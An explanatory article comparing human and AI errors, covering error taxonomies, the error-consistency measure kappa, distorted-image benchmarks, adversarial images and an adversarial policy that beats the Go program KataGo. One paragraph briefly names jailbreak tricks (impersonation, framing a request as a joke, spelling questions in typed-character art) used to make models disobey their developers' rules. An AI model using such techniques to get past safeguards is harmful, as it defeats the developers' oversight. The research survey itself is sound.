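# Do AI systems make human-like mistakes or alien ones?

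## What it means for an error to be human-like

Researchers who compare human and machine error ask whether artificial intelligence (AI) systems fail on the same problems as people, whether they give the same wrong answers, and whether people can predict the failures or at least notice them afterwards. The comparison matters in practice because professions developed their checks around mistakes that people commonly make. Hospital staff write on a limb before surgery so that the surgeon operates on the right one. Bookkeepers enter every transaction in two accounts so that a wrong figure in one won't match the other. Appeals courts let a second set of judges correct the first. The security technologist Bruce Schneier and the data scientist Nathan Sanders give these three examples in *AI Mistakes Are Very Different from Human Mistakes* (2025), and add that casinos rotate their dealers because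 people make mistakes when they do one task for too long.

A check of this kind works only if someone knew beforehand where errors were likely. For example, a pen mark on the limb most directly addresses operations on the wrong side of the body, which make up 70 to 81% of wrong-site operations, according to estimates cited in *Innovative Technology System to Prevent Wrong Site Surgery and Capture Near Misses*. Wrong-site surgery persists despite checklists and protocols, so knowing where people err does not by itself prevent the errors. When an AI system takes over part of the work, the old checks remain useful to the extent that its errors resemble the human ones they were designed to catch.

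### Slips, lapses and mistakes

The psychologist James Reason gave what is probably the best-known account of human error; *What do family physicians consider an error?* found his definition the most common in the medical literature. In *The Nature and Varieties of Human Error*, a chapter of his book *The Human Contribution*, Reason sorts errors by what the person intended. Slips and lapses are failures to carry out a sound plan. In a slip, the person does something they did not intend, as when a physician who means to prescribe 0.5 milligrams writes 5. In a lapse, memory fails, as when a nurse gives a dose late. In a mistake, the person carries out the plan as intended, but the plan is wrong. Reason's example is a junior doctor who does not reduce the dose of an antibiotic for a patient with kidney disease, not knowing that such patients need less. In everyday English all three are called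 mistakes, and most writers on AI use the word the same way.

James Reason argues that errors follow a pattern. When the attention, memory or knowledge needed for the right response is missing, the mind falls back on whatever response is frequent and familiar in that setting. In 1982 a bus driver in Wales drove a double-decker into a low railway bridge, and six people died. He normally drove that route in a single-decker. A milder example is a children's game in which the answers to a series of questions are oak, croak, joke, cloak and smoke. When they are then asked what the white of an egg is called, most people say "yolk".

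Because the fallback is regular, different people tend to make the same error in the same situation. In British railway studies, a very large proportion of the trains that passed a stop signal did so at a relatively small number of signals, which suggests that bad signal placement was more to blame than careless driving. Anyone who knows the line can say where the next such error will probably happen.

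Different types of error need different remedies. The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's workplace-safety regulator, calls human failure "normal and predictable". It advises employers that training will not eliminate slips and lapses, which happen to highly trained people doing familiar work, but that better design can make them rarer. For mistakes, it recommends training on good procedures. *Understanding adverse events* (Reason, 1995) likewise argues that error types in hospitals have different mechanisms and need different methods of risk management.

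### The case that language models err differently

In a January 2025 essay mainly about large language models, the programs behind chatbots, Schneier and Sanders argue that human errors cluster at the edge of a person's knowledge. Someone who gets one calculus problem wrong will probably get others wrong too, and will often admit to not knowing calculus. Fatigue and distraction also make human errors more frequent in ways that a supervisor can anticipate. Language models' errors, they argue, are spread fairly evenly over all topics, so a model might be as likely to fail at calculus as to propose that cabbages eat goats, and it states falsehoods as confidently as truths. A firm that uses a model on a business problem therefore has to be sure both that the model can work out what makes a product profitable and that it "won't forget what money is".

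The essay gives examples of this but no measurements. Whether errors scatter evenly and whether stated confidence carries no information are empirical questions, and the answers may differ between the models of early 2025 and later ones.

The description of human errors in this contrast also needs some correction. Errors at the edge of knowledge, accompanied by an "I don't know", are what Reason would call knowledge-based mistakes. Slips, by contrast, happen during routine work that a person is skilled at, and the person feels no doubt. Reason describes absent-mindedness as a penalty for being skilled. The Welsh bus driver knew how to drive, but he carried a habit over into the wrong vehicle, an error other drivers would understand at once. A more defensible form of Schneier and Sanders's claim is that human errors, including the confident ones, follow patterns that other people know from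 their own experience, and that many errors of language models do not.

Some of the mistakes AI models make resemble human ones. Small changes in the wording of a question can produce very different answers from a model, but pollsters see the same thing in people. Models tend to repeat what was common in their training text, such as guessing "America" when the right answer is a more obscure place, which may be related to the human habit of answering with whatever comes to mind first. Some models retrieve facts from the beginning and end of a long document better than facts from the middle, much as a distracted reader might. Some of the tricks that get a model to disobey its developers' rules, such as claiming to be somebody else or saying the request is a joke, also work on people. Others wouldn't, such as one research group's method of getting a model to answer dangerous questions by spelling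 them out in pictures made of typed characters.

Schneier and Sanders suggest two approaches. Developers could train models to make more human-like mistakes by penalising unintelligible errors more heavily than intelligible ones. They could also build checks suited to machines, such as asking a model the same question many times in slightly different words, which a person would not tolerate, and combining the answers.

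An alien error is a mistake that a competent person would not make on that input and would not expect another competent agent to make. Some writers use human-expert precedents, past cases in which well-meaning, competent people caused harm, to estimate how AI might cause harm. Those cases involve errors that colleagues could recognise, so the amount of harm already reflects whatever the colleagues caught. If AI systems make errors that no colleague would think to look for, the precedents may understate the risk.

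### Jagged capability

People also predict each other's errors by inferring one skill from another. They assume without checking, for example, that someone who can solve differential equations can compare two decimals. That inference is unreliable for a system with jagged capability, meaning that it does well on some tasks but fails on others that people find no harder.

AI's uneven ability is usually called "jagged intelligence", a term from Andrej Karpathy, one of OpenAI's founding researchers. *Phrase* (O'Toole, 2026), a posting to the American Dialect Society's mailing list, reproduces the July 2024 message in which he introduced it. He gave the example that leading models could solve complex mathematical problems yet wrongly answer whether 9.11 or 9.9 is bigger. A 2023 paper on office work had already described a "jagged technological frontier". *How 'jagged intelligence' can reframe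 the AI debate* (Metz, 2026) quotes Karpathy as writing, also in 2024, that some things work extremely well by human standards while others fail catastrophically, and "it's not always obvious which is which". He thought that in people, by contrast, knowledge and problem-solving abilities are highly correlated and improve together from birth to adulthood.

The Indian Express, which ran the same story in April 2026, describes a later example. When a software engineer in Sri Lanka told several chatbots that he had to take his car to a repair shop 50 metres away and asked whether to walk or drive, they told him to walk.

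Jaggedness is a matter of degree, and it has to be measured against people, whose abilities are also uneven. *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability* (Morris, Altman and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind paper, proposes scoring each of a model's abilities in standard deviations above or below the human average and using the spread of those scores as an index of jaggedness. A model that is better than people by the same margin at everything scores zero. In the paper's worked example, Gemini 2.5 Pro stood 1.99 standard deviations above a human expert average on a mathematics competition and 1.02 below the human average on a set of visual puzzles, for an index of 1.50. Its successor, Gemini 3 Pro, stood 2.29 and 0.47 above, and the index fell to 0.91. Two benchmarks are far too few to establish a trend, and the paper offers the figures only as an illustration, but they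 show that a particular weakness can disappear within one generation of models. This is a reason to treat any single embarrassing example, including the one about decimals, as evidence that may be out of date.

Morris and colleagues point out that a system can be human-level on average without being human-like, a distinction that applies well beyond their index. They also warn that users who see a model at its best may overestimate how well it performs at its worst.

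### Four tests

An index of jaggedness compares whole tasks, so it doesn't show which items a system gets wrong within a task or what wrong answers it gives. Those details determine whether a colleague or a checklist would catch the error. Four tests together show how human-like a system's errors are. The location test is whether the system misses the same items that people miss, and the form test is whether it gives the same wrong answers. The foresight test is whether people can predict the mistake, and the recognition test is whether they notice it once the system has made it.

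A system can pass any one of these and fail another. Location and form depend on how the machine's answers line up with human answers, while foresight and recognition depend on what people know and pay attention to. If a person and a machine both misidentify the same blurred outline of a cat, but the person says "dog" and the machine says "lorry", the errors share a location but differ in form. The chatbots that recommended a walk to the repair shop failed on foresight, since hardly anyone would have expected trouble with such a question, but anyone who owns a car recognises the error immediately. The opposite can also happen. A hospital might know that its software occasionally misplaces a decimal point, and its staff might still overlook a particular wrong dose, because 5 milligrams looks as ordinary on a chart as 0.5.

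People don't all make the same errors, and they don't always predict or catch each other's. James Reason points out that many errors go unnoticed by both the person who makes them and everyone nearby. The sensible standard for a human-like machine is therefore how closely people's errors resemble one another's and how well people predict and catch them.

### Measuring shared errors

For the test of location there is a standard measure. Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, call it error consistency and write it κ (kappa), after a statistic that social scientists use for agreement between raters. Accuracy cannot do the job, since two systems that are each right 90% of the time may fail on entirely different items. Nor can a plain count of agreements, because two good performers agree on most items simply by both being right. The measure therefore subtracts the agreement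 that chance would produce:

κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

Agreement here means that both are right or both are wrong. A score of 0 means the two agree as often as chance would predict, 1 means their errors overlap completely, and a negative score means their errors overlap less than chance would predict.

Suppose a person answers 80 of 100 items correctly and a machine answers 90. If their errors are unrelated, both will be right on 0.8 × 0.9 = 72% of items and both wrong on 0.2 × 0.1 = 2%, so the expected agreement is 0.74. Now suppose that they in fact agree on 80 items. Then κ = (0.80 − 0.74) / (1 − 0.74) = 0.23. The items divide as follows, with the numbers expected by chance in brackets:

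| | Machine right | Machine wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Person right | 75 (72) | 5 (8) |
| Person wrong | 15 (18) | 5 (2) |

Suppose a person gets 20 of 100 items wrong, a machine gets 10 wrong, and they share 5 of these errors, where chance would give 2. Whether this overlap is good depends on how the machine is used. If a hospital or firm compares the two sets of answers, it will see disagreements on the 20 items that only one of them got wrong. It will miss at most the 5 shared errors, and only those where both gave the same wrong answer. If all 10 of the machine's errors were among the person's 20, the machine would be more human-like but a worse second reader.

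What the figure of 0.23 means depends on how accurate the person and the machine each are. *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency* (Klein, Meven and colleagues, 2025) explains that when two decision makers are equally accurate, κ equals the share of responses that one would have to copy from the other, answering independently the rest of the time, to produce the overlap. When their accuracies differ, the difference limits how high κ can go. In the example the machine makes only 10 errors, so κ could not rise above 0.62 even if the person shared every one of them. If a machine is never wrong, κ is exactly zero whatever the person does, so κ becomes less informative as systems approach perfect accuracy. Klein and colleagues recommend choosing items that people get right about half the time, because κ then equals the copied share regardless of the machine's accuracy.

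κ is also imprecise in small samples. One shared error more or fewer in the example would change it by almost 0.08, and in simulations by Klein and colleagues, the 95% confidence interval still spans about 0.2 with 400 items. Because κ records only whether each answer is right or wrong, it cannot show whether errors take the same form. If one observer calls a cat a dog and the other calls it a lorry, κ counts that as agreement. Even a high κ would not prove that two systems work alike internally. Geirhos and colleagues treat shared errors as necessary but not sufficient for that conclusion.

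Accuracy and κ can diverge. *More Accurate, Less Human* (Athreya and Malladi, 2026) tested 45 vision models on sorting 80 filled-in silhouettes into 16 categories, and compared the results with those of ten people who had seen the same images in an earlier study. Thirty-four models were more accurate than the people, but only four of those matched the average κ between one person and another. The median κ for the other 30 was 78% of that human level, still well above chance. Part of the shortfall could come from the cap on κ, since a model that makes fewer errors than people has fewer to share. Athreya and Malladi argue that the gap is not an artefact of measurement because κ can vary independently of accuracy, but it can do so only within the limits that Klein and colleagues derive. With only 80 images, the ranking of individual models is also unreliable. It seems safer to conclude that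 a model's accuracy on these silhouettes was a poor guide to whether it failed on the ones that people fail on.

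## Recognising objects in distorted images

Researchers have been measuring error consistency longest in object recognition, the task of naming what a picture shows. People and image-recognition networks both get about 96% of ordinary photographs right, which leaves few errors to compare, so researchers distort the pictures until both begin to fail. For a network, a distorted picture is an out-of-distribution input, meaning it is unlike the network's training data.

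### The first measurements

Geirhos and colleagues introduced κ for this purpose in 2020, using answers that ten people had given in an earlier experiment. Each person saw each picture for 200 milliseconds, about the length of a single glance, and then chose one of 16 categories, such as car, dog or chair. There were three kinds of distorted picture. Edge images were line drawings that software had extracted from photographs, and silhouettes were outlines filled in with black. Cue-conflict images combined the shape of one object with the surface texture of another, such as a cat's outline with an elephant's skin. Each person saw 1,280 cue-conflict images, 160 edge images and 160 silhouettes.

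The researchers showed the same pictures to sixteen convolutional networks, then the standard design for image recognition. These networks detect patterns in small patches of an image and combine them into larger patterns. All sixteen had learned from ImageNet, a collection of about 1.3 million photographs labelled with 1,000 classes. Many of those classes are very specific, so the researchers averaged each network's scores across related classes. A network's score for "dog", for example, was the average of its scores for all the dog breeds.

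On the cue-conflict images, the average κ between two people was 0.331. Between people and ResNet-50, a widely used network, it was 0.068. The researchers also tested CORnet-S, which was modelled on the primate visual system and led a public ranking of brain-like networks. Its κ was 0.066 with people but 0.711 with ResNet-50, so the two networks failed on much the same images and overlapped far more than two people did. AlexNet, a network from 2012, had a κ of 0.080 with people, so the newer networks were no more human-like on this measure. Geirhos and colleagues concluded that people and networks very likely use different strategies.

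Part of the gap between 0.331 and 0.068 follows from accuracy alone. People named the shape correctly in about 78% of cue-conflict images and ResNet-50 in 18%. Even if a person had correctly named every image that ResNet-50 did, one would have been right and the other wrong on 60 images in 100. They could therefore agree on at most 40%, compared with 32% expected by chance, so κ could not exceed 0.12. ResNet-50's κ of 0.068 is more than half that limit. On the line drawings, where people scored 87% and ResNet-50 14%, the limit was about 0.05, so a κ near zero there means very little.

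The silhouettes allow a fairer comparison between people and networks, because people scored 75% and ResNet-50 54%, close enough that κ could exceed 0.5. On these images, the networks that did better on ImageNet also made more human-like errors. The κ of 0.711 between CORnet-S and ResNet-50 was not limited by a difference in accuracy, because the two networks were equally accurate on the cue-conflict images. The 2020 results are therefore strong evidence that the networks shared errors with one another, but weaker evidence that they shared few with people.

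### Texture and shape

ResNet-50 scored only 18% on the cue-conflict images because the researchers counted the shape as the right answer and the network mostly went by texture, a tendency called texture bias. People shown the same images go mostly by shape. In ordinary photographs, texture is a good guide to what an object is, since cats have fur and elephants have wrinkled grey skin. Training only on labelled photographs therefore does little to make a network learn outlines when texture is enough to identify the object.

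Because of texture bias, networks differ from people in the wrong answers they give as well as in which images they get wrong. When a picture shows a cat's shape with an elephant's skin texture, a person sees a cat but the network answers "elephant". Most people looking at the picture would find that answer alien, but someone who knows about the bias could predict it.

If texture bias causes the mismatch, training that reduces the bias should make errors more human-like. Geirhos and colleagues tested this with networks trained partly or wholly on ImageNet pictures repainted in the styles of various paintings, so that texture no longer identified the object. A network that chose shape over texture 21% of the time had a κ of 0.068 with people, compared with 0.098 for one that did so 35% of the time and 0.195 for one that did so 81% of the time.

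This supports texture bias as a cause, but the size of its effect is uncertain. A network that relies on shape also gets more cue-conflict images right, which raises the limit on κ, so κ could have risen even if the network's remaining errors were no more human-like than before. A network that favoured shape four times out of five still scored well below 0.331.

### More data and higher accuracy

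A year later the accuracy gap had largely closed. *Partial success in closing the gap between human and machine vision* (Geirhos, Narayanappa and colleagues, 2021) compared the answers of 52 models with 85,120 answers from 90 people, some newly collected and some reused, on 17 sets of distorted images. These sets added sketches, blur, noise, low contrast, false colours and rotation to the earlier kinds of distortion. Some of the models were vision transformers, a newer design that relates patches from all over an image to one another, and some had learned from up to 940 million images.

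The best models matched or beat people on most of the 17 sets. More training data improved accuracy more than new designs did. The people were at some disadvantage because they again saw each picture for only 200 milliseconds, followed by a masking pattern that cut short any further processing. The researchers chose this setup to make the comparison fair to networks that process an image in a single pass, and they acknowledge that people might do better with more time.

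Errors did not converge in the same way. The table gives the results for five of the models, averaged over all 17 sets. ResNet-50's κ is higher here than in 2020 because the average covers many more kinds of image.

| Model | Training images | Accuracy | κ with people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noisy Student | 300 million | 83% | 0.169 |
| CLIP | 400 million | 71% | 0.281 |
| SWSL (ResNeXt-101) | 940 million | 70% | 0.237 |
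| ResNet-50 | 1.3 million | 56% | 0.208 |
| ResNet-50, trained on deliberately altered images | 1.3 million | 50% | 0.240 |

Noisy Student was the most accurate model but had one of the lower scores for human-like errors (κ). The version of ResNet-50 trained on deliberately altered images was less accurate than the standard version but had a higher κ. This training also gave networks a stronger preference for shape than nearly all other networks. Their vision still differed from human vision in other ways, since rotating a picture by 90 degrees cut their accuracy by 50%.

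CLIP, an OpenAI model trained to match images from the web with their accompanying text, came closest to people. Geirhos and colleagues tried to find out why. The amount of data could not fully account for it, because Noisy Student had learned from almost as much. Better labels did not seem to be the reason, because a ResNet-50 trained on all of ImageNet as relabelled by CLIP was no more robust than one trained on the original labels. Training on images and text together was not enough, since a ResNet-50 trained that way did poorly on most of the distorted images. The researchers concluded that the training method and the transformer design worked in combination, though this explains little about why the combination helped.

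The average also combines two different patterns. On five sets (sketches, silhouettes, line drawings, cue-conflict images and blurred images), people were still more accurate than the models, and more accurate models made more human-like errors. On sketches, CLIP and a few other models agreed with people almost as much as people agreed with each other. On the other twelve sets, where the best models were more accurate than people, κ did not increase with accuracy. The limit on κ may partly explain this, because it rises as a model's accuracy approaches that of people and falls as the model moves further ahead of them.

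Most of the models, whatever their design, still failed on the same images as one another. Geirhos and colleagues suggest that they had learned the same shortcuts, cues that predict the right answer in the training data but have nothing to do with the task. If so, a model's training data should matter more than its design. On line drawings, κ was 0.68 between ResNet-50 and VGG-16, a quite different network trained on the same photographs, but 0.10 between ResNet-50 and another ResNet-50 trained on the repainted photographs. The difference was smaller on cue-conflict images (0.59 against 0.27) and almost absent on silhouettes (0.71 against 0.67), so shortcuts in the training data probably don't explain all of the agreement.

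### How far the figures can be trusted

These comparisons rest on κ, and Klein and colleagues later examined how much it can support. Their reading of κ as a share of copied results extends to observers of unequal accuracy. If a person is right with probability *p*, a machine is right with probability *q*, and the machine copies a share *c* of the person's results, then:

κ = *c* × 2*p*(1 − *p*) / [*p*(1 − *q*) + *q*(1 − *p*)]

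When ResNet-50 is compared with people on the 2020 cue-conflict images, the factor that multiplies *c* is about 0.5, so a κ of 0.068 corresponds to a copied share of about 13%. Two people have similar accuracies, so a κ of 0.331 between them corresponds to a copied share of about a third. The gap is still large, but smaller than the raw κ values suggest.

Converting κ into a copied share doesn't fully remove the effect of accuracy, because accuracy also limits how large the copied share can be. A network that is right on 18% of images can copy at most 23% of the results of a person who is right on 78%, since copying more would make it right on more than 18%. There is also a limit when the machine is more accurate than the person. A model that gets 90% right can copy at most a third of the results of someone who gets 70% right.

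Klein and colleagues then reanalysed the 2021 data to see how much the chance selection of images could have affected the scores. They repeatedly drew random samples from the recorded answers and recalculated each model's κ to get a range of plausible values. The ranges were too wide to separate any model from those ranked next to it. The difference between 0.237 and 0.240 in the table above, for example, is too small to rank one model over the other. They found similar uncertainty in Brain-Score, a public ranking of how closely models resemble the brain, which bases part of its score on the 2021 answers. CLIP-type models came first, but any of the top ten could have been second. They had to estimate the Brain-Score ranges from summary figures because nobody had stored the models' individual answers.

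The main finding of 2021, that people agreed with one another more than any model agreed with them, held up. Sampling error cannot explain that gap, but unequal accuracy may explain part of it. Klein and colleagues point out that in many of the 2021 conditions, people and models differed so much in accuracy that κ had to be low, while pairs of people were closer in accuracy. They think the gap is probably real, but its size is harder to establish. By their rule of thumb, an experiment to measure it would need at least 1,000 trials per observer.

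### Distortions that are rare on the web

There was also reason to doubt the accuracy results of 2021. A model that has learned from hundreds of millions of web images has probably met plenty of blurred, noisy and badly compressed ones, so it may do well on such pictures because they are familiar. Li, Klein and colleagues (2025), in *LAION-C*, searched a large collection of web images and easily found examples of the distortions in an older, widely used test. They then designed six that were unlikely to occur there:

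- Mosaic rebuilds the picture from small tiles, each of them a different photograph of a similar colour.
- Glitched shifts strips of the picture sideways and separates its colours.
- Vertical lines redraws the picture as short, bent line segments.
- Geometric shapes covers it with circles, squares and stars.
- Stickers covers it with scraps of other photographs.
- Luminance checkerboard brightens and darkens alternate squares.

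Nineteen students each classified 600 images, 11,400 trials in total, and each student saw two of the six distortions. They could look at each picture for 2.5 seconds, more than twelve times as long as in the earlier experiments, which weakens the objection that people had no time to think. The table compares the best person on each distortion with the best of the models for which Li and colleagues list detailed results. Scores are averaged over five levels of severity.

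| Distortion | Average person | Best person | Best model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mosaic | 51% | 58% | 54% |
| Glitched | 71% | 79% | 78% |
| Vertical lines | 44% | 55% | 58% |
| Geometric shapes | 34% | 40% | 81% |
| Stickers | 29% | 36% | 53% |
| Luminance checkerboard | 53% | 63% | 99% |

The best single model averaged 67.5% over all six distortions, compared with 55.2% for the best human scores and 47.0% for the average person. GPT-4o, a general-purpose OpenAI model from 2024 that can also read images, scored 54.1% on part of the set. A few years earlier, people had been far ahead of models on unfamiliar distortions. Familiarity with the test images is unlikely to explain the reversal.

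The models' lead over people depended on the type of distortion. They did little better than the best people, or slightly worse, on pictures that had been cut up or redrawn, and far better on pictures with objects hidden or lit strangely. At the highest severity, stickers cover about 92% of the object. Li and colleagues think that some models still identify it from the visible background, which would be a shortcut in the sense of the 2021 study. When they trained one model further on images with the new distortions, its accuracy on vertical lines rose from 51% to 94%. The distorted pictures evidently contain a good deal of information that people cannot use.

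LAION-C shows that models have passed human accuracy, but its evidence that their errors still differ from people's is weaker and needs support from other studies. The κ between models and people is 0.15 to 0.45 according to a figure caption and 0 to 0.4 according to the main text. Li and colleagues observe that this is about the range found for older models and conclude that models have become more accurate without becoming more human-like. But only one person saw each image, so there is no κ between people for comparison, and the paper gives no confidence intervals. If κ between people were 0.45 on such difficult images, the best models would already agree with people as much as people agree with one another.

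### Difficulty measured by human accuracy

Xu, Dickens and colleagues (2026), in *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?*, returned to the human answers of 2021, which do allow comparisons between people. Their concern was that earlier studies had averaged over pictures of very different difficulty. The settings of a blur filter and a contrast filter have no common scale, and some settings leave a picture that nobody can recognise. They therefore scored each of 65 combinations of distortion and severity by how far it lowered human accuracy:

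Δ = (mean accuracy on distorted images − mean accuracy on undistorted images) / standard deviation on undistorted images

Before applying the formula, they converted accuracies to log-odds, so that a drop from 99% to 98% counts for more than one from 60% to 59%. The scores fell into four groups, which they call reference, near, far and extreme. In the extreme group people were guessing and their errors had little in common, so it makes no sense to ask whether a machine's errors there are human-like. Difficulty also shaped human errors more than the type of distortion did. People tended to confuse objects in similar ways on two kinds of picture if the pictures were about equally hard, even when they looked quite different.

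The study also tests the form of mistakes directly, which κ cannot do, by measuring how often two observers choose the same wrong category for images they both get wrong. In the near group, where pictures are harder than normal but still mostly recognisable, several models agreed with people on the wrong category for such images almost as often as people agreed with each other.

The models did worse on location. In the near group, κ between people stayed above κ between models and people for every type of distortion. For two of them, low contrast and a filter that leaves only fine detail, κ between people rose somewhat as the images got harder, even though accuracy fell, because people increasingly failed on the same images. Results in the far group were less regular. With heavy blur, for example, people were often more accurate than the models, but the difference in κ narrowed.

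Vision-language models, which, like CLIP, learn from images and text together, resembled people most consistently across the near and far groups. The paper's abstract and introduction contradict each other on whether convolutional networks or vision transformers come closer to people in each group, so neither ordering is safe to rely on. The vision-language models' lead agrees with the 2021 results for CLIP but does not independently confirm them, because both comparisons use the same human answers, from four people per condition. Xu and colleagues write that no model comes close to the level of agreement between people. That is true of κ, but their figures for shared wrong answers in the near group are more favourable to the models.

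Between 2020 and 2025, the best models went from far less accurate than people on distorted images to more accurate. Their errors became more human-like in some respects, especially in models trained on very large collections of images and text, but they still differ from human errors. Part of the remaining gap in κ is a consequence of accuracy itself. However, people tend to find the same images hard, and the models' errors only partly fall on those images. An inspector who rechecked the images she found difficult would probably catch more of a colleague's errors than of an equally accurate model's.

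## Inputs chosen to make a system fail: altered images and Go

The blur, noise and stickers in these studies were the same for every model. A researcher can instead tailor the change to one network. Even a network that names almost every ordinary photograph correctly may then fail on almost any photograph the researcher picks. An input chosen or altered to make a system fail is called an adversarial input.

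Adversarial inputs reveal a gap between average-case and worst-case performance that accuracy figures don't show. Average-case performance is how well a system does on the inputs it normally receives, and worst-case performance is how well it does on the least favourable input anyone can find. People tend to infer one from the other. A strong chess player sometimes blunders against a beginner, but no beginner can reliably make this happen.

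### Changes too small to see

In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) tested networks that recognised photographs and handwritten digits. For each picture, they searched for the smallest change that would make the network give a wrong answer. They always found one, and the altered pictures were hard to tell from the originals by eye. AlexNet labelled several of them "ostrich".

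Random changes do far less damage. When the researchers added so much random noise to the digits that people could hardly read them, a network still got 51% right. Deliberate changes about a sixteenth as large reduced accuracy to zero. Some of the altered digits also fooled networks they were not made for. One network misread 20% of the digits altered to fool a somewhat larger one, but it misread none of the digits with random noise, even though the noise changed them more.

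A year later, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, proposed an explanation that readers can check by hand. Suppose a program scores how much a picture looks like a panda by multiplying each input value by a weight and adding up the results. A colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels has three values per pixel, or 150,528 in all. Each weight is either 0.01 or −0.01, and the input values run from 0 to 1. Image files commonly store these values in steps of 1/255, and a change of one step is too small to see.

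Now raise every value that has a positive weight by one step, and lower every value that has a negative weight by one step. Each change pushes the score up, so the total is:

150,528 × 0.01 × 1/255 ≈ 5.9

If the steps go up or down at random instead, most of them cancel out. The typical total then grows only with the square root of the number of values:

√150,528 × 0.01 × 1/255 ≈ 0.015

The aligned change therefore shifts the score 388 times as much as the random one, although both alter every value by the same invisible amount. If the program converts its score into a probability with the usual logistic formula, a shift of 5.9 can raise the probability of "panda" from 5% to 95%, while a shift of 0.015 would leave it at about 5%.

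Real networks are more complicated than this, but Goodfellow and his co-authors argued that they behave linearly enough for the same thing to happen. They tested this with a quick method that moves every input value a fixed distance in whichever direction increases the network's error. On handwritten digits altered this way, which people could still read easily, one network got 89.4% wrong, with an average confidence of 97.6%. Training a network on such digits cut its error rate on them to 17.9%, but its average confidence when wrong was still 81.4%. Training on randomly altered digits hardly helped.

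The linear explanation holds exactly for simple models and is disputed for deep networks. Many deep networks are linear only within small regions of the space of possible inputs, with different weights in each region. If the explanation were right, a picture and its altered copy should lie in the same region, but *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) found that they lay in different ones, and that adversarial changes crossed more boundaries between regions than random changes did. Thousands of invisible changes can still add up to a large one, but this is probably not the whole reason that deep networks are vulnerable.

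### Confident labels for static

Networks can also be fooled by images that, unlike a slightly altered panda, show nothing a person would recognise. Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014) made such images in *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, and a network labelled some of them as familiar objects with more than 99% confidence. In an example from the Straits Times' *How can we tell good AI from bad?*, a network labelled static "robin" with over 99.5% certainty.

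The researchers had to search for these images, because the network did not classify just any static as a robin. They started with random pixels, altered them at random, and kept the versions that the network scored higher. After 20,000 rounds, the static had reached 99% confidence for only 45 of the network's 1,000 classes, and the median confidence was about 22%. The network also had to divide its confidence among those 1,000 classes, with no option for an image that showed nothing.

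The search worked much better with images built from regular patterns, where the median confidence reached 88% after 5,000 rounds. Many of these images contained a recognisable cue. The "baseball" had red stitching on a white background, and the "starfish" had the orange of a starfish and the blue of water. Nguyen and his co-authors concluded that networks tend to learn local details rather than the overall structure of an object, which resembles the texture bias that other researchers later measured. After retraining, networks that read digits learned to reject the old images, but a new search found others that fooled them.

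### How alien these errors are

Calling an unaltered-looking panda an ostrich seems a clear case of an alien error. Several later studies complicate that verdict.

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argued in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* that a network misreads altered pictures because it relies on useful information that people cannot see and that an attacker can easily alter. They altered pictures so that a network misread them, relabelled each picture with the wrong answer, and trained a new network on the result. A person looking at this training set would see dogs labelled as cats. Yet the new network did well above chance on ordinary, correctly labelled pictures. The invisible changes must therefore have contained patterns that help to tell cats from dogs.

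Other researchers tested whether people can also pick up on these patterns. Zhou and Firestone (2019), in *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, showed people images that had fooled networks, including some of the patterned ones, and asked which label the machine had chosen. People picked the machine's label more often than chance. Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, showed people altered photographs very briefly and found that the changes pushed their answers towards the machine's error. Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023), in *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*, found a slight influence even when people could look for as long as they liked.

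So human and machine vision have more in common than the panda and ostrich examples suggest. But the effects on people are small, and they appear when an experimenter asks people to choose between a few answers. Picking "baseball" from a short list after seeing red stitching is much easier than predicting in advance that a network will call the pattern a baseball. Nobody with time to look would call the altered panda an ostrich. For someone checking the machine's work, the errors are still alien, even if their cause is less mysterious than it first appeared.

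Researchers have not found a general fix. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) is a theoretical paper on why the weakness is so widespread. The problem also affects robots controlled by networks that combine vision and language. *Robustness as a Transferable Skill* (2026) reviews research on these robots and reports that physical changes to a scene can directly alter their movements. Many defences exist, but engineers typically have to optimise them separately for each system.

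### KataGo and the circular groups

The board game Go is a good test of whether the weakness disappears once a system is good enough at its task, because Go programs play far better than any person. Two players take turns placing black and white stones on a grid, usually 19 by 19. A player captures a connected group of enemy stones by occupying every empty point next to it.

Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, attacked KataGo, then the strongest publicly available Go program. KataGo learned by playing against itself. Before each move, its network suggests promising moves and estimates the chance of winning, and a search then examines possible continuations. KataGo plays better when it searches more positions. The researchers trained a second program, the adversary, only to beat a fixed copy of KataGo. The adversary could consult KataGo's network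 while planning, but on the board it could only place stones or pass, like any other player.

The researchers' first adversary won 99.9% of its games against KataGo playing without search, by getting it to pass too early. A game ends when both players pass, and KataGo was then behind under the scoring rules in use, although it estimated its chance of winning at over 99.5%. A simple rule against early passing stopped this completely. The researchers then trained a new adversary against the corrected program, and this one found a different weakness.

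This second adversary won 97.3% of 1,000 games against the original KataGo when KataGo searched 4,096 positions per move. The researchers estimate that KataGo is much stronger than the best human players at that setting. KataGo still lost 72% of 50 games when it searched 10 million positions per move, which takes over an hour on a good home computer. Training the adversary took about 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo.

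The adversary won without playing good Go. In one typical game, its opening moves were so poor that KataGo estimated its own chance of winning at above 90% before the tenth move. The adversary then placed a small group of stones that looked lost, and KataGo surrounded it with a ring of its own stones. Over more than 100 moves, the adversary enclosed that ring from outside. Until move 189, KataGo could have saved the ring with simple moves that a player with only a few months' experience might have found, but it played elsewhere and lost the whole ring. In games like this, KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, often until one move before the capture.

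David Wu, KataGo's developer, suggested that the network counts the empty points next to a group by passing information from stone to stone. When the stones form a ring, it may count the same points several times and so judge the group to be very safe. Whatever the cause, KataGo's skill evidently did not depend on the concept of a surrounded group that beginners learn.

One of the researchers, a Go novice, defeated the adversary, which ranked at about the level of a novice on a public Go server. The adversary beat KataGo, and KataGo could beat professionals, but professionals could easily beat the adversary.

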